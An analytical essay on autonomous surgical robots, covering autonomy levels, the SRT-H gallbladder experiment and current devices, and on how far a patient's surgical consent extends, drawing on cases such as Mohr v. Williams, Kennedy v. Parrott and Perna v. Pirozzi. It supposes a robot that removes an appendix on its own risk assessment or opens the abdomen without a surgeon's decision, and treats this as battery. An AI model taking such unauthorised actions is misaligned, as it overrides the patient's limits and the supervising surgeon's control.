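# Autonomous surgical robots and the limits of a patient's consent

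## Surgical robots that act on their own, and what consent is

A surgical robot is a powered machine that holds instruments in or against a patient's body and moves them during an operation. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. A surgeon sits at a console and works hand controls, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient but do nothing on their own. An autonomous surgical robot selects and carries out at least some surgical actions without a surgeon commanding each movement. Such robots already mill bone and remove prostate tissue in patients, and they have begun to work on soft organs in laboratories.

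A patient ordinarily has to consent to an operation beforehand, and that consent has limits. Surgeons sometimes find, while the patient is asleep, that the next useful step is outside those limits, and courts and professional bodies have long argued over what a surgeon may do then. A robot that chooses its own next step could reach the same point.

### Levels of autonomy

Self-driving cars had a scale of automation before medical robots did. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a six-level scale for medicine. Its example for Level 3 is a powered artificial leg, so the surgical example for that level in the table below comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024).

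| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | A remote-controlled robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the instrument while the surgeon keeps continuous control | A virtual fixture: a software boundary that keeps the instrument inside, or out of, a defined region |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs one task after the surgeon starts it | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it |
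| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan, which a human selects or approves | TSolution One, which plans a joint replacement and mills the bone while the surgeon watches |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident", like a trainee operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | A "robotic surgeon", which in 2017 was still science fiction |

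Up to Level 3, a human approves the strategy before the robot acts on it. At Level 4, the robot makes decisions during the operation. Yang and colleagues saw a regulatory problem with Level 5 robots, and possibly Level 4 ones, because they are practising medicine as well as being devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices but leaves the practice of medicine to the profession.

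Products on the market were well below that point when Lee and colleagues counted them. They screened 37,981 records, mostly of devices that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, and found 49 surgical robots. They graded 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. (Their scale starts at 1, so a robot that only copies the surgeon's hands counts as Level 1, rather than Level 0 as it does for Yang and colleagues.) The three Level 3 robots were a system that proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide, a system that harvests hair follicles for transplant, and TSolution One. With all the Level 2 and Level 3 robots, the surgeon reviewed and decided what the robot should execute. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data with their clearance, including all three at Level 3.

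These grades involve a good deal of judgement. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, one step above Lee's grade, along with laser eye surgery. In the eye procedure, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut in a programmed sequence. The lower grade seems better, because the 2017 definition of Level 4 requires a machine that makes medical decisions, and a laser following a programmed sequence makes none. Level 4 makes sense if the test is whether the surgeon or the machine removes the tissue. For consent, the grade matters less than whether the machine can take a step that no human has already approved.

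### The SRT-H experiment

In July 2025 *Science Robotics* published an experiment that came closer to such a machine. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team centred on Johns Hopkins University had a robot carry out part of a gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy) on organs taken from dead pigs.

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Two tubes run to it: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. The surgeon has to close both with clips and cut them before removing the gallbladder. The team divided this phase into 17 tasks, listed in full in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left tube, returning to a home position after each one, cuts the tube and returns again. Those are the first nine tasks, and the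 other eight repeat the clipping, cutting and returning on the right tube.

Two neural networks controlled the robot, a da Vinci, which surgeons normally operate by hand. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, the upper network looked at the five latest camera frames every three seconds and gave an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction. The lower network turned the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. Both networks had learned by imitation from about 18,000 recorded demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident, gave the demonstrations, although press accounts describe the robot as having learned from surgeons. The assistants deliberately started some recordings from bad positions so that the networks would learn to recover.

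The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight test organs, none of which it had encountered in training. ZME Science, a popular science site, reports that it corrected itself about six times per organ on average. A video on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows one of these corrections, in which the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once and the upper network redirects it to one. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41 percent longer.

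Eight successes in eight attempts is a small sample. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in every ten would still complete eight in a row about one time in seventeen. The team points out that a longer procedure is harder because every task has to succeed. At 99 percent reliability per task, a run of 17 tasks would succeed only about 84 percent of the time.

The tests also left out much of a real operation. The tissue did not move with breathing or bleed, though one demonstration used red dye. The 17 tasks began after someone had dissected the two tubes free and ended before the gallbladder was detached from the liver. People reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told the *Guardian* that it was "really a full procedure", which is an overstatement because the robot performed only the clipping and cutting phase. The term used in the paper's abstract,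 "step-level autonomy", is more exact. ZME Science grades the robot at Level 4.

Two further gaps bear directly on consent. When Hansen and colleagues gathered the training organs, they discarded about 10 percent for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. That was sensible for building a dataset, and it doesn't show how they chose the eight test organs, but unusual anatomy is a common reason for an operation to depart from its plan. The trials also involved only clipping and cutting. The robot's upper network had learned 17 tasks and a short list of corrective motions. It had no instruction for removing an appendix or sampling a suspicious lump, so the robot could make mistakes within the planned operation but could hardly start a different one.

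### What autonomous systems do in patients now

Work on living animals has progressed slowly since then. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* recounts that an earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, operated on a live pig in 2022, but with specially marked tissue and a predetermined plan. In September 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* reported a robot that had learned from 849 demonstrations in live animals how to remove the appendix. It completed the operation in three of four live rabbits under "shared autonomy", meaning that a human had part of the control. A robot at Johns Hopkins has also performed part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), which reports a talk by the computer scientist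 Mathias Unberath. Other demonstrations involve no autonomy of this kind. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), two humanoid robots stood at the table for gallbladder removals on two live pigs, but a surgeon at a console moved the instruments, and the team clipped the duct with ordinary keyhole tools.

The use of surgical robots in human patients is still close to what Lee and colleagues described. Nordqvist (2026) wrote in September, in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. The systematic review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* also identifies no Level 4 or Level 5 device in clinical use, but its figures come from a count of the same 49 robots, so they add little independent support.

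Most of the recent change is in orthopaedics, and most of the evidence comes from companies. THINK Surgical (2026) announced in May that surgeons had used its handheld TMINI robot, a Level 2 device in Lee's grading, in 5,000 knee replacements, up from 1,000 a year before. Another knee robot, from Monogram Technologies, is more autonomous. The FDA cleared a semi-autonomous version in March 2025, and Zimmer Biomet (2026), the manufacturer that now markets it, said in February 2026 that a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous version" was in clinical trials. Despite that description, the robot falls short of Level 5. *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*, published by Fierce Biotech, reports that the robot plans its bone cuts from CT scans before surgery and sets boundaries for the saw, and that in the fully autonomous version a foot pedal operates the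 cutting. In a second statement, from November 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) gave no evidence of use but set out a "vision" for products in which robots execute defined tasks under a surgeon's oversight.

The robots that now cut patients without a hand guiding every stroke appear, from the public record, to be carrying out plans that a surgeon has approved. Unberath made the same distinction about safety. He argued that one can judge a machine that executes a fixed plan by how accurately it follows the plan, whereas a machine that chooses its moves needs testing across the whole range of conditions in which it will choose. The distinction also applies to consent. A patient can look at a fixed plan and agree to it, but if the machine chooses its moves, she has to agree to a range of possible actions, some of which nobody may have described to her.

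Researchers are working towards machines of the second sort, and ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, has a programme on autonomous robots for treating stroke. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that robots will take on some actions during operations, including responses to emergencies, while surgeons remain in charge.

### Informed consent

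Suppose such a machine exists. A woman with painful gallstones sees a surgeon, who recommends removing her gallbladder by keyhole surgery, through a few small cuts. The surgeon explains that a robot will perform the operation, and that the surgeon will watch throughout and can stop or overrule it. The woman agrees and signs a form. The robot is at Level 4. No hospital can buy one, and SRT-H managed only the middle part of what such a robot would have to do.

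Her agreement is informed consent if she gave it voluntarily, had the capacity to decide, and had heard what mattered to the decision. Capacity is the ability to make this choice at this time. Under the usual tests, a person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to use it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If a patient has capacity, her choice stands even if her doctor thinks it is a bad one. Capacity can come and go, and a patient under general anaesthetic has none. Most of the difficulty with unplanned surgery arises because nobody can ask the woman anything from the moment she is asleep until she has properly woken.

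Consent is not voluntary if it is obtained through force, threats or pressure that overrides a person's will. Advice, even strong advice, does not make consent involuntary, and neither does the pressure of the illness itself, as when a woman agrees to surgery because her pain has become unbearable.

Courts have argued over disclosure more than any other element of consent. The surgeon must explain the operation, its purpose, its significant risks and benefits, and the reasonable alternatives, including, here, leaving the gallbladder alone. The amount of detail the law requires varies from place to place. Some courts ask what a responsible doctor would have disclosed, and others ask what a reasonable patient in her position would have wanted to know. These tests can lead to different conclusions about what the surgeon must say about a robot. Doctors may regard it as one more instrument that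 hardly needs separate discussion, while a patient may care a great deal about who or what is going to cut her.

Ethicists tend to say that the patient must also understand what she is told, since a person who has misunderstood a proposal has not really accepted it. The law generally requires only that the surgeon take reasonable care to explain, because no one can observe a patient's understanding directly and few patients could learn their own operation in detail. Most surgeons could not fully understand a system like SRT-H either, because a trained network generates its next instruction. It is more realistic to require that the patient understand what the machine may do to her and who is watching it.

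Finally, the patient must authorise the operation. She can listen to the explanation and nod at the right moments without doing so.

The consent form should record all this, but it is only evidence of the patient's permission. Her signature would prove very little if the surgeon had explained nothing before she signed. If she had agreed aloud after a careful discussion and the form had then been lost, her consent would normally still be valid, although hospitals and some laws require written consent for surgery. She can also withdraw her consent after signing, even in the corridor outside the operating room.

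The difference seldom causes trouble for a human surgeon, because the surgeon who had the conversation usually remembers it. But if a robot's software contained only the text of the form, its record might be incomplete. The woman may have told the surgeon that she wants to keep her ovaries whatever happens, or that she dreads waking up with a large scar, and a form that reads "laparoscopic cholecystectomy" would show neither.

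### Battery and negligence

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a problem with a patient's consent to surgery can give rise to two civil wrongs, called battery and negligence. Battery is intentionally touching a person without her permission or some other legal justification, so surgery without either is battery. Negligence is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care.

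Suppose the clip applier again moves toward both tubes, but the robot fails to correct itself and injures our patient's main bile duct. She agreed to have a robot clip and cut in that part of her body, so she consented to the touching. Her complaint is that somebody designed, tested or supervised the machine without enough care, which is a claim of negligence. To win, she would have to show, normally with expert evidence, that someone fell below the proper standard of care, and that this caused her injury.

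Suppose the robot clips and cuts perfectly, but also removes her appendix because its software rates it as a future risk. This looks like battery, even if the work is neat and she recovers with no extra pain. She doesn't have to prove an injury or call an expert to say that the technique was poor. The good result is no defence, although it may keep her compensation low.

People often confuse a third situation with the second. The robot does only the planned operation, with due care, but the bile duct suffers an injury that can happen even in well-performed surgery, and the surgeon had never mentioned the risk. Most common-law courts also treat this as negligence. The woman's permission was real because she knew in broad terms what operation she was agreeing to, and the fault lies in the poor explanation. She would usually have to show that proper information would have changed the decision.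 Courts differ slightly on where the boundary lies, but they widely treat battery as a question of whether there was permission for the act at all, and negligence as a question of how well people did their jobs, including explaining the operation.

Applying this to robots takes some care. A machine cannot currently be sued, so any claim must be brought against a person or an organisation. Battery also requires an intentional touching, and its rules were developed for touching by people, so it is uncertain how they apply to a movement that a network selected and no human specifically intended. Still, the division exposes a weakness in how engineers evaluate these systems. The SRT-H trials measured success rates, smoothness of motion and time taken, which all concern the quality of the work. A robot could score perfectly on all of them and still do something to a patient that she had not consented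 to.

### The question

The woman is asleep, and the robot has clipped the duct and the artery, when the camera shows something that nobody discussed with her. It might be bleeding that the robot cannot control through the small cuts, so that saving her means opening the abdomen. It might be an odd-looking growth on an ovary, which could be cancer but could equally be harmless, and which will look the same next week. Or the gallbladder might be stuck to the bowel, so that the robot can finish the planned operation only by cutting something that was not part of the plan.

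If something arises during surgery that the patient did not agree to, the robot could carry on with the part she did agree to, stop and hold still, call on the supervising surgeon, or deal with the new problem itself. Calling on the surgeon will often be right, but it does not settle what may be done, because the surgeon's permission to operate also comes from the patient and extends only as far as she allowed.

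## What a patient's consent covers

The consent of the woman with gallstones is limited in four ways: what may be done, to which part of the body, for what purpose, and by whom. She has agreed that a robot may remove her gallbladder to stop her pain, with a surgeon watching. We discuss what it takes for a patient to accept a machine as the operator in the next section, and we assume here that she has accepted it.

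An act has to fit every part of the patient's consent. If the robot removed a sliver of healthy liver from beside the gallbladder for a research project, it would cut in roughly the right place with the right instruments, but for a purpose she had never heard of. NHS England's *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy consent form* (2022), a template that English hospitals can adapt, has room for all four parts. It names the operation, has boxes for the site and for the reasons for surgery, and includes a statement that the "operating person" may not have met the patient before.

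### Movements, steps, procedures and goals

How much a consent covers depends on how finely it describes the operation. At the finest level, removing a gallbladder is a long series of movements, such as closing the jaws of a clip applier. It can also be described more broadly as a series of steps, like the 17 tasks in the SRT-H experiment. Most patients and surgeons would call it a procedure, laparoscopic cholecystectomy. At the broadest level, it is a treatment whose goal is to end the trouble that gallstones cause.

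Suppose a clip slips and the cystic duct needs a fourth one. The woman's consent covers the fourth clip if she agreed to the procedure, but not if she agreed to the 17 steps, with three clips on each tube. Now suppose she also has a stone in the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. Taking out the stone is not part of removing a gallbladder, so consent to the procedure alone does not obviously cover it, but consent to the goal would.

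Surgeons and courts have mostly settled on the procedure as what a patient consents to, and leave the surgeon to choose the method. Consent to individual movements would be useless, because no surgeon could list them and no patient could assess the list. Consent to a goal would be too broad, because many different operations might serve it and the patient might refuse some of them if asked. Within the procedure, the surgeon may do only what serves its purpose, and may not go beyond the procedure just because something else might help.

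A robot's task list is a poor guide to what a patient has consented to. Engineers divide an operation into steps that suit the training of a network, and the patient never sees the list. She may have agreed to a fourth clip even if the list doesn't include one. If the robot had also learned to remove an appendix, that task would be on its list whether or not she had agreed to it.

### The other ear

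American courts were debating what a patient's consent covers long before surgical robots existed. In 1905 the Minnesota Supreme Court heard the case of a woman who had consulted an ear specialist in St Paul about her right ear. He found a growth in it and advised removing the growth and some small bones he thought were probably diseased. She agreed. He had not been able to see properly into her left ear, and she believed it was healthy.

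Once she was unconscious, he examined the left ear thoroughly and found it in a worse state than the right, which was better than he had expected. He showed the left ear to her family doctor, who was there at her request and did not object, and then operated on it instead of the right. The work was skilful, but she claimed that it had badly damaged her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court upheld that order and refused to throw out her claim.

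Writing for the court in *Mohr v. Williams*, Brown compared consent to a contract. A patient who weighs the risks of a particular operation and accepts it authorises the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Brown left the methods of treatment almost entirely to the surgeon. He also accepted that a surgeon who finds an unexpected condition during the agreed operation may extend the surgery to deal with it if it would otherwise endanger the patient's life or health.

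That did not excuse the ear specialist. He had found the disease through a separate examination, after deciding that the agreed operation was unnecessary, and the evidence did not establish that the left ear needed immediate surgery. The family doctor's silence did not prove consent either, because he had come to calm the patient's nerves and nothing showed that he had authority to change the operation. Brown left a jury to decide whether the patient had authorised the surgery. If she had not, it was battery even if the surgeon meant well, but the jury would take his good faith and any benefit to her into account when setting compensation.

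### An examination, but no operation

*Mohr* concerned which part of the body the patient's consent covered. Mary Schloendorff's case better illustrates how consent can be limited to a purpose. In 1908, doctors at the New York Hospital found a lump in her and, by her account, told her they could identify it only by examining her under ether. She said she agreed to the examination but told one of the doctors, the night nurse and the doctor who gave her the gas that there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, surgeons removed a tumour. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers.

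In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), a patient said that she had let doctors put her to sleep to examine a lump, and that they had then cut it out. The doctors and several nurses contradicted her, but the Court of Appeals of New York had to assume that her story was true because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". He said that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait. On Schloendorff's account, her permission to examine the lump did not extend to removing it.

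She still lost her suit against the hospital, because the court held that its doctors acted on their own responsibility and not as its servants. The appeal was decided on who was answerable for the wrong, so Cardozo's sentence carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025), an article based on newly found hospital records, notes that earlier scholars questioned using the case as a symbol of patients' self-determination.

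### Cysts found during an appendectomy

Both of those opinions read consent narrowly, but the North Carolina Supreme Court read it more broadly in 1956. Phoebe Kennedy had agreed to have her appendix removed. Through the incision, her surgeon, Fountain Parrott, saw enlarged cysts on her ovaries, slightly less than an inch across. He thought they were large enough to be potentially dangerous, so he punctured them. She later developed phlebitis, an inflammation of a vein, in her leg. She first sued for negligence, but by the appeal she was arguing that she had never authorised anyone to touch the cysts. Expert witnesses testified that puncturing them was accepted practice and that they would have done the same.

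In *Kennedy v. Parrott*, the court ruled against the patient without sending the case to a jury (Barnhill, 1956). It held that consent to major internal surgery is "general in nature" unless there is proof to the contrary. The surgeon may extend the operation to remedy an abnormal or diseased condition in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgement requires it. The rule applies only while the patient cannot consent and nobody with authority to consent for her is immediately available.

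Barnhill gave several reasons. The strict rule dated from a time before anaesthesia, when surgeons operated in patients' homes on people who were awake and could answer a question. Both sides also knew that surgeons could not complete the diagnosis of an internal illness until they had made the incision. Someone therefore had to act for the sleeping patient. Quoting an earlier decision, *Bennan v. Parsonnet*, Barnhill gave that role to the surgeon, the skilled person she had chosen and whose judgement she trusted. Finally, the alternative was to close the wound, wait for her to wake and tell her that she had cysts which might cause serious trouble later, even though the puncture was simple and the incision already made.

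Consent came out wider in *Kennedy* than in *Mohr* because the two judges interpreted a patient's silence differently. In *Mohr*, Brown thought consent resembled a contract for a named operation and excluded whatever the patient had not agreed to. In *Kennedy*, Barnhill thought the relationship was less like a contract, since patients rarely specify what a surgeon is to do. On his view, consent covers a nearby problem that good surgery would deal with, unless the patient has excluded it. Anaesthesia can't explain the difference, because the ear patient in *Mohr* was under anaesthetic too. The disagreement is over how much consent to imply, since even *Mohr* left room for some, as Lewis (1906) made plain in *Mohr v. Williams* when the case came back to the Minnesota court.

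The facts also differed. A patient who has her abdomen opened knows that the surgeon may find something unexpected there, but the ear patient had no reason to think that an operation on her right ear would involve the left one. The ear specialist would probably have lost under Barnhill's rule too, because the left ear is not in the area of an operation on the right. It is less clear whether Parrott would have won under Brown's rule, because the cysts might have endangered Kennedy's health one day but nobody had shown that they were about to.

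The narrower rule survived elsewhere after *Kennedy*. *Chambers v. Nottebaum*, a Florida decision from the following year, quotes the older formula, under which a surgeon may extend an operation without consent if the new condition endangers life or health. Two of Barnhill's reasons have also weakened. Scans now reveal much of what surgeons in 1956 could learn only by cutting, so surgeons can discuss more of the possibilities with the patient beforehand. And many patients no longer choose their surgeon. In NHS Wales' *Consent Form 1* (2024), the patient accepts that the hospital cannot guarantee that a particular person will operate. If a patient learns the surgeon's name only on the morning of the operation, it is difficult to treat the surgeon as her chosen representative.

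### Clauses that allow further surgery

Hospitals often try to deal with the problem through a clause about extensions, meaning surgery beyond the planned procedure while the patient cannot decide. The Welsh form has a narrow clause. The Texas Medical Disclosure Panel's *Disclosure and Consent*, which the state prescribes for many operations, has a wider one. Its predecessor, printed as a *Figure* in the Texas Administrative Code, was wider still. *Surgery or Procedures*, a form from CAHO, a consortium of Indian hospitals, also has a broad clause.

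| Form | When further surgery may happen | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| NHS Wales | Only if "necessary to save my life or to prevent serious harm to my health" | Not stated |
| Texas Medical Disclosure Panel, current form | Another condition requires it, and the providers believe it is needed | "Physicians/health care providers" |
| Texas Administrative Code, earlier form | Another condition requires it, and the further procedure is "advisable" | The physician, associates, technical assistants and other providers |
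| CAHO | An unforeseen condition may call for urgent surgery, and the further procedure is "necessary or desirable" | The named surgeon "or his designee" |

The forms also differ in what the patient's signature does. In Texas she signs the words "I authorize", which grants permission. In Wales she signs "I understand" that extra procedures will happen only in certain circumstances. On its face, that is a promise from the hospital to limit extra procedures, and it is doubtful whether it gives the surgeon any authority to perform them. If a Welsh surgeon must perform an extra procedure to save her life, the better legal basis is the emergency exception, which permits urgent and necessary treatment when nobody can consent in time and no refusal is known.

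Courts tend to read a broad clause together with the operation named on the form, so that it covers related problems that come up during that operation rather than anything the surgeon thinks wise. They are also reluctant to let standard wording override a limit that the patient set herself. Under *Kennedy*, too, proof that the patient agreed to less defeats the presumption of general consent. The Texas Medical Disclosure Panel's *Disclosure and Consent Form*, the rule that prescribes the Texas wording, requires a separate form for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. It would be strange if the general clause on the ordinary form let a surgeon remove a womb without the discussion that the separate form is meant to ensure.

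Many ethicists object, more basically, that a patient can't give informed consent to something nobody has described to her. Others reply that people may sensibly leave some decisions to a person they trust, and that waking the patient for every surprise would not serve her well. Both sides can accept a clause that covers small, closely related steps. They disagree about larger steps, where the objection seems stronger because the patient would normally have had views if someone had asked.

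Surgeons can often ask before surgery for contingency consent, which is permission for a named further action if a named event occurs. Our patient might agree that if the robot cannot control bleeding through the small cuts, the surgeon may open her abdomen. *Decision making and consent* (2020), guidance from the GMC, which regulates British doctors, advises them to explore in advance what options a patient might prefer as treatment progresses. Both NHS forms have a box for extra procedures that may become necessary, with a line for blood transfusion and a blank space for anything else.

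However, the box prompts the surgeon to write down the extra procedure but not the event that would justify it. If the box says "open surgery", a robot working from the form alone could not tell whether the patient agreed to open surgery to save her life or to finish the operation twenty minutes sooner. Contingency consent also covers only events that somebody foresaw, so hospitals keep the general clause as well.

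### Can a surgeon's-judgement clause cover a robot?

The people who drafted these clauses were presumably thinking of human surgeons, so applying the wording to a robot takes some interpretation. The current Texas form is a good test because it is official and fairly broad. In it, the patient authorises her physicians and health care providers to use their professional judgement and to do what "they believe" is needed. A robot is not a physician, and calling it a health care provider would stretch the term. A network's score for a possible action is also not a professional's belief that the patient needs it.

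The clause causes no special trouble if the robot stops and the supervising surgeon examines the finding, decides that the patient needs more surgery and tells the robot to perform it, because the surgeon has made the judgement.

The case is harder if the robot starts the extension itself while the surgeon watches and says nothing. It is unclear whether not pressing the stop button counts as approval. The family doctor in *Mohr* also looked on without objecting, and the court did not treat that as decisive. The comparison is imperfect, because nothing showed that the family doctor had authority to change the operation, whereas the Texas clause gives the surgeon that authority. But the surgeon has to use it, and a surgeon who lets one of the robot's instructions pass in the few seconds before the next may not have judged it at all.

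An extension clause exists for events that nobody foresaw, and it requires a professional to judge that this patient needs this surgery. A surgeon who chooses a robot with a good record has not made that judgement about an unforeseen event. If the surgeon had considered the event beforehand and approved the robot's response, someone could have told the patient and asked for contingency consent. A defender of the robot might say that the surgeon exercised judgement earlier, by choosing the robot, much as a senior surgeon lets a capable trainee continue alone, and CAHO's phrase "or his designee" seems to allow this reading. But a trainee is a professional who can make the required judgement on the spot.

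A better argument for the robot rests on the reason for the wording, not the wording itself. The passage from *Bennan* that Barnhill adopted lists what the sleeping patient's representative needs: an appreciation of the duty, the knowledge and skill to act wisely and promptly, and the patient's confidence. A robot might one day recognise dangerous findings more reliably than most surgeons, and it would certainly be prompt. It is much less clear that a robot could appreciate a duty to a patient. In our example, the patient's confidence was partly in the surgeon who promised to watch and overrule the machine. The GMC places the duty to be satisfied that there is consent, or some other valid authority, on doctors, physician associates and anaesthesia associates, all of them people it can hold to account.

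If robots become better than surgeons at these decisions, that will be a good reason to ask patients for express permission to let robots make them, but not to read an old clause as if patients had already given it. Existing clauses that rely on a surgeon's judgement should not count as permission for an extension that only the robot has chosen. This objection does not apply to the Welsh wording, which names no decision-maker, but that wording probably grants no permission either.

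### The gallbladder operation

Suppose our patient signed the NHS England form, which has almost the same narrow clause as the Welsh one. Suppose also that the surgeon left the box for extra procedures blank, and that nothing the patient said in conversation changed the scope of her consent.

Her consent covers an extra clip on the cystic duct. Closing that duct is part of removing a gallbladder, the form does not specify the number of clips, and even Brown left methods to the surgeon. A fourth clip would depart from the robot's programmed sequence, which might be a good reason for an engineer to make the robot stop, but the patient's permission does not depend on that sequence.

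Her consent almost certainly covers an additional port as well. A port is a short tube through the wall of the abdomen that lets instruments in, and each one needs its own small cut. If she ticked the form's box for "Other port site incisions", her consent clearly covers it. If she didn't, the case is slightly weaker because a new port means a new wound and scar, but she agreed to keyhole surgery, which has no fixed number of cuts. A surgeon who told her to expect four cuts was probably describing the usual operation. It would be different if she had said she would accept no more than four.

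Whether consent to gallbladder removal covers an X-ray of the bile duct is disputed. In this test, an intraoperative cholangiogram, the surgeon usually passes a fine tube into the cystic duct, injects dye and takes X-rays, which can reveal stones in the main duct or clarify confusing anatomy. General Surgeons Australia's assessment form, *Simple Laparoscopic cholecystectomy +/- Intraoperative Cholangiogram* (2024), describes the X-ray as an optional part of the operation, and surgeons who use that description can fairly say that consent to the operation includes it. The NHS England form lists photographs and tissue samples among possible additional procedures, but not this X-ray.

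In England, the answer depends on whether the X-ray is a method of removing the gallbladder safely or a separate procedure. If it is a method, the surgeon may choose it like any other. If it is a separate procedure, the form allows it only to save her life or prevent serious harm, and a routine check for stones would seldom qualify. The case for calling it a method is stronger when the X-ray identifies a duct before the surgeon cuts it, which directly serves the agreed operation, than when it looks for stones elsewhere, which may lead to further surgery that she hasn't discussed. The surgeon could remove the doubt by mentioning the X-ray beforehand.

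Conversion to open surgery is a much bigger step than the X-ray, but it is more clearly within her consent. The form lists it under risks, which is a little odd because, unlike an infection, conversion is something the surgical team decides to do. But the form also states that the team may decide an open approach would be better, that she will then have a larger cut and scar, and that recovery will usually take longer. By signing, she agrees to the course of treatment described on the form. That comes close to contingency consent, although "better" is a loose condition. General Surgeons Australia also includes conversion among the specific risks that a surgeon must explain. If she had told the surgeon to stop rather than leave her with a large scar, conversion would fall outside her consent.

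However, the form lets "the team" decide whether to convert to open surgery. If a robot opened the patient's abdomen on its own assessment, she would undergo surgery she had accepted as a possibility, but without the human decision she had good reason to expect. Her consent therefore covers conversion when the supervising surgeon decides on it, but whether it also covers a robot's decision to convert is disputed.

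The patient's consent to gallbladder removal doesn't cover removing a normal appendix, whoever decides to do it. Removing the appendix isn't part of the operation and does nothing for gallstones, and the appendix poses no danger to her. The broader authorities don't permit it either, because Barnhill's rule covers abnormal or diseased conditions, and the Texas and Indian clauses apply when the surgeon discovers a condition that calls for treatment.

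The nearest thing to support comes from the Kentucky case *Tabor v. Scobee*. Milliken (1952) was inclined to think that a patient having her fallopian tubes removed would impliedly consent to the removal of an inflamed appendix, because scientists generally considered the organ useless and a potential danger. He was discussing a hypothetical inflamed appendix, but the reason he gave would apply equally to a healthy one, which suggests that the reason is too broad. Almost any organ is a potential danger, so the same reasoning could be used to justify letting a robot rank organs by future risk and remove several of them.

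The size of the extra surgery does not explain these results. The risks listed on the NHS England form include accidental injury to the bowel, after which the team may have to remove a section of it. That is more serious than losing an appendix, but it would repair damage from the operation she agreed to, and she was told about it on the form. If she had wanted her appendix out at the same time, she could have said so beforehand, and the surgeon could have written it in the box.

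## Consent to a machine as the operator

So far we have assumed that the woman with gallstones accepted a robot as her operator. Suppose another patient signs the same form for the same operation, but her surgeon tells her only that it will be "robotic", and she pictures the surgeon at the controls. Once she is asleep, the surgeon starts a Level 4 machine and watches while it decides where to clip and when to cut. The robot removes only her gallbladder. Did she consent to having a robot as her operator?

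One argument that a patient who agreed to surgery did not consent to a robot performing it comes from cases about substitute surgeons. It assumes that a patient consents to surgery by a particular operator, and that a robot which chooses its own actions is an operator. If both premises are true, a surgeon who hands the operation to such a robot without telling the patient has exceeded her consent, much as if a stranger had operated.

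### The surgeon who was off duty

In May 1977, Thomas Perna needed surgery for kidney stones at a New Jersey hospital. He said he asked for Michael Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before. The consent form he signed authorised "Dr. Pirozzi and his assistants". Pirozzi was off duty that day, and two colleagues from his practice operated instead, unaware that the form named only him. The practice shared its patients and chose the surgeon just before each operation, but nothing showed that Perna knew this. He learned who had operated when complications brought him back to hospital in June.

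The Supreme Court of New Jersey, in *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), held that patients have a right to decide whether to have surgery and, except in an emergency, who performs it. If Perna had agreed only to surgery by Pirozzi, as he said, the two surgeons who operated instead had committed battery, however well they did the work. He could recover damages for any injury the operation caused, even if nobody had been careless, and for his distress at later learning who had operated. Pirozzi had not touched him, so the claim against Pirozzi was for breaching his duty to a patient who had chosen him. The court did not decide whose account was right, but ordered a new trial because the first judge had wrongly kept some evidence from the jury.

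The first premise needs qualifying, because patients do not always choose an individual. The court accepted that a practice may explain that any of its members might operate, and that a patient may agree to surgery by a supervised trainee. A patient who signs a form like the Welsh one, which promises no named surgeon, leaves open only which person will operate, since nothing in the form suggests that the operator might not be a person. That answers the objection a defender of the undisclosed robot could make, that she cannot rely on *Perna* because she had no particular operator in mind.

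A surgeon can be in the room without being the operating surgeon. The court quoted a 1982 opinion of the American Medical Association, under which, when a surgeon merely assists a trainee, the trainee is the operating surgeon and the patient has to be told. By analogy, a surgeon who watches a Level 4 robot work is the assistant.

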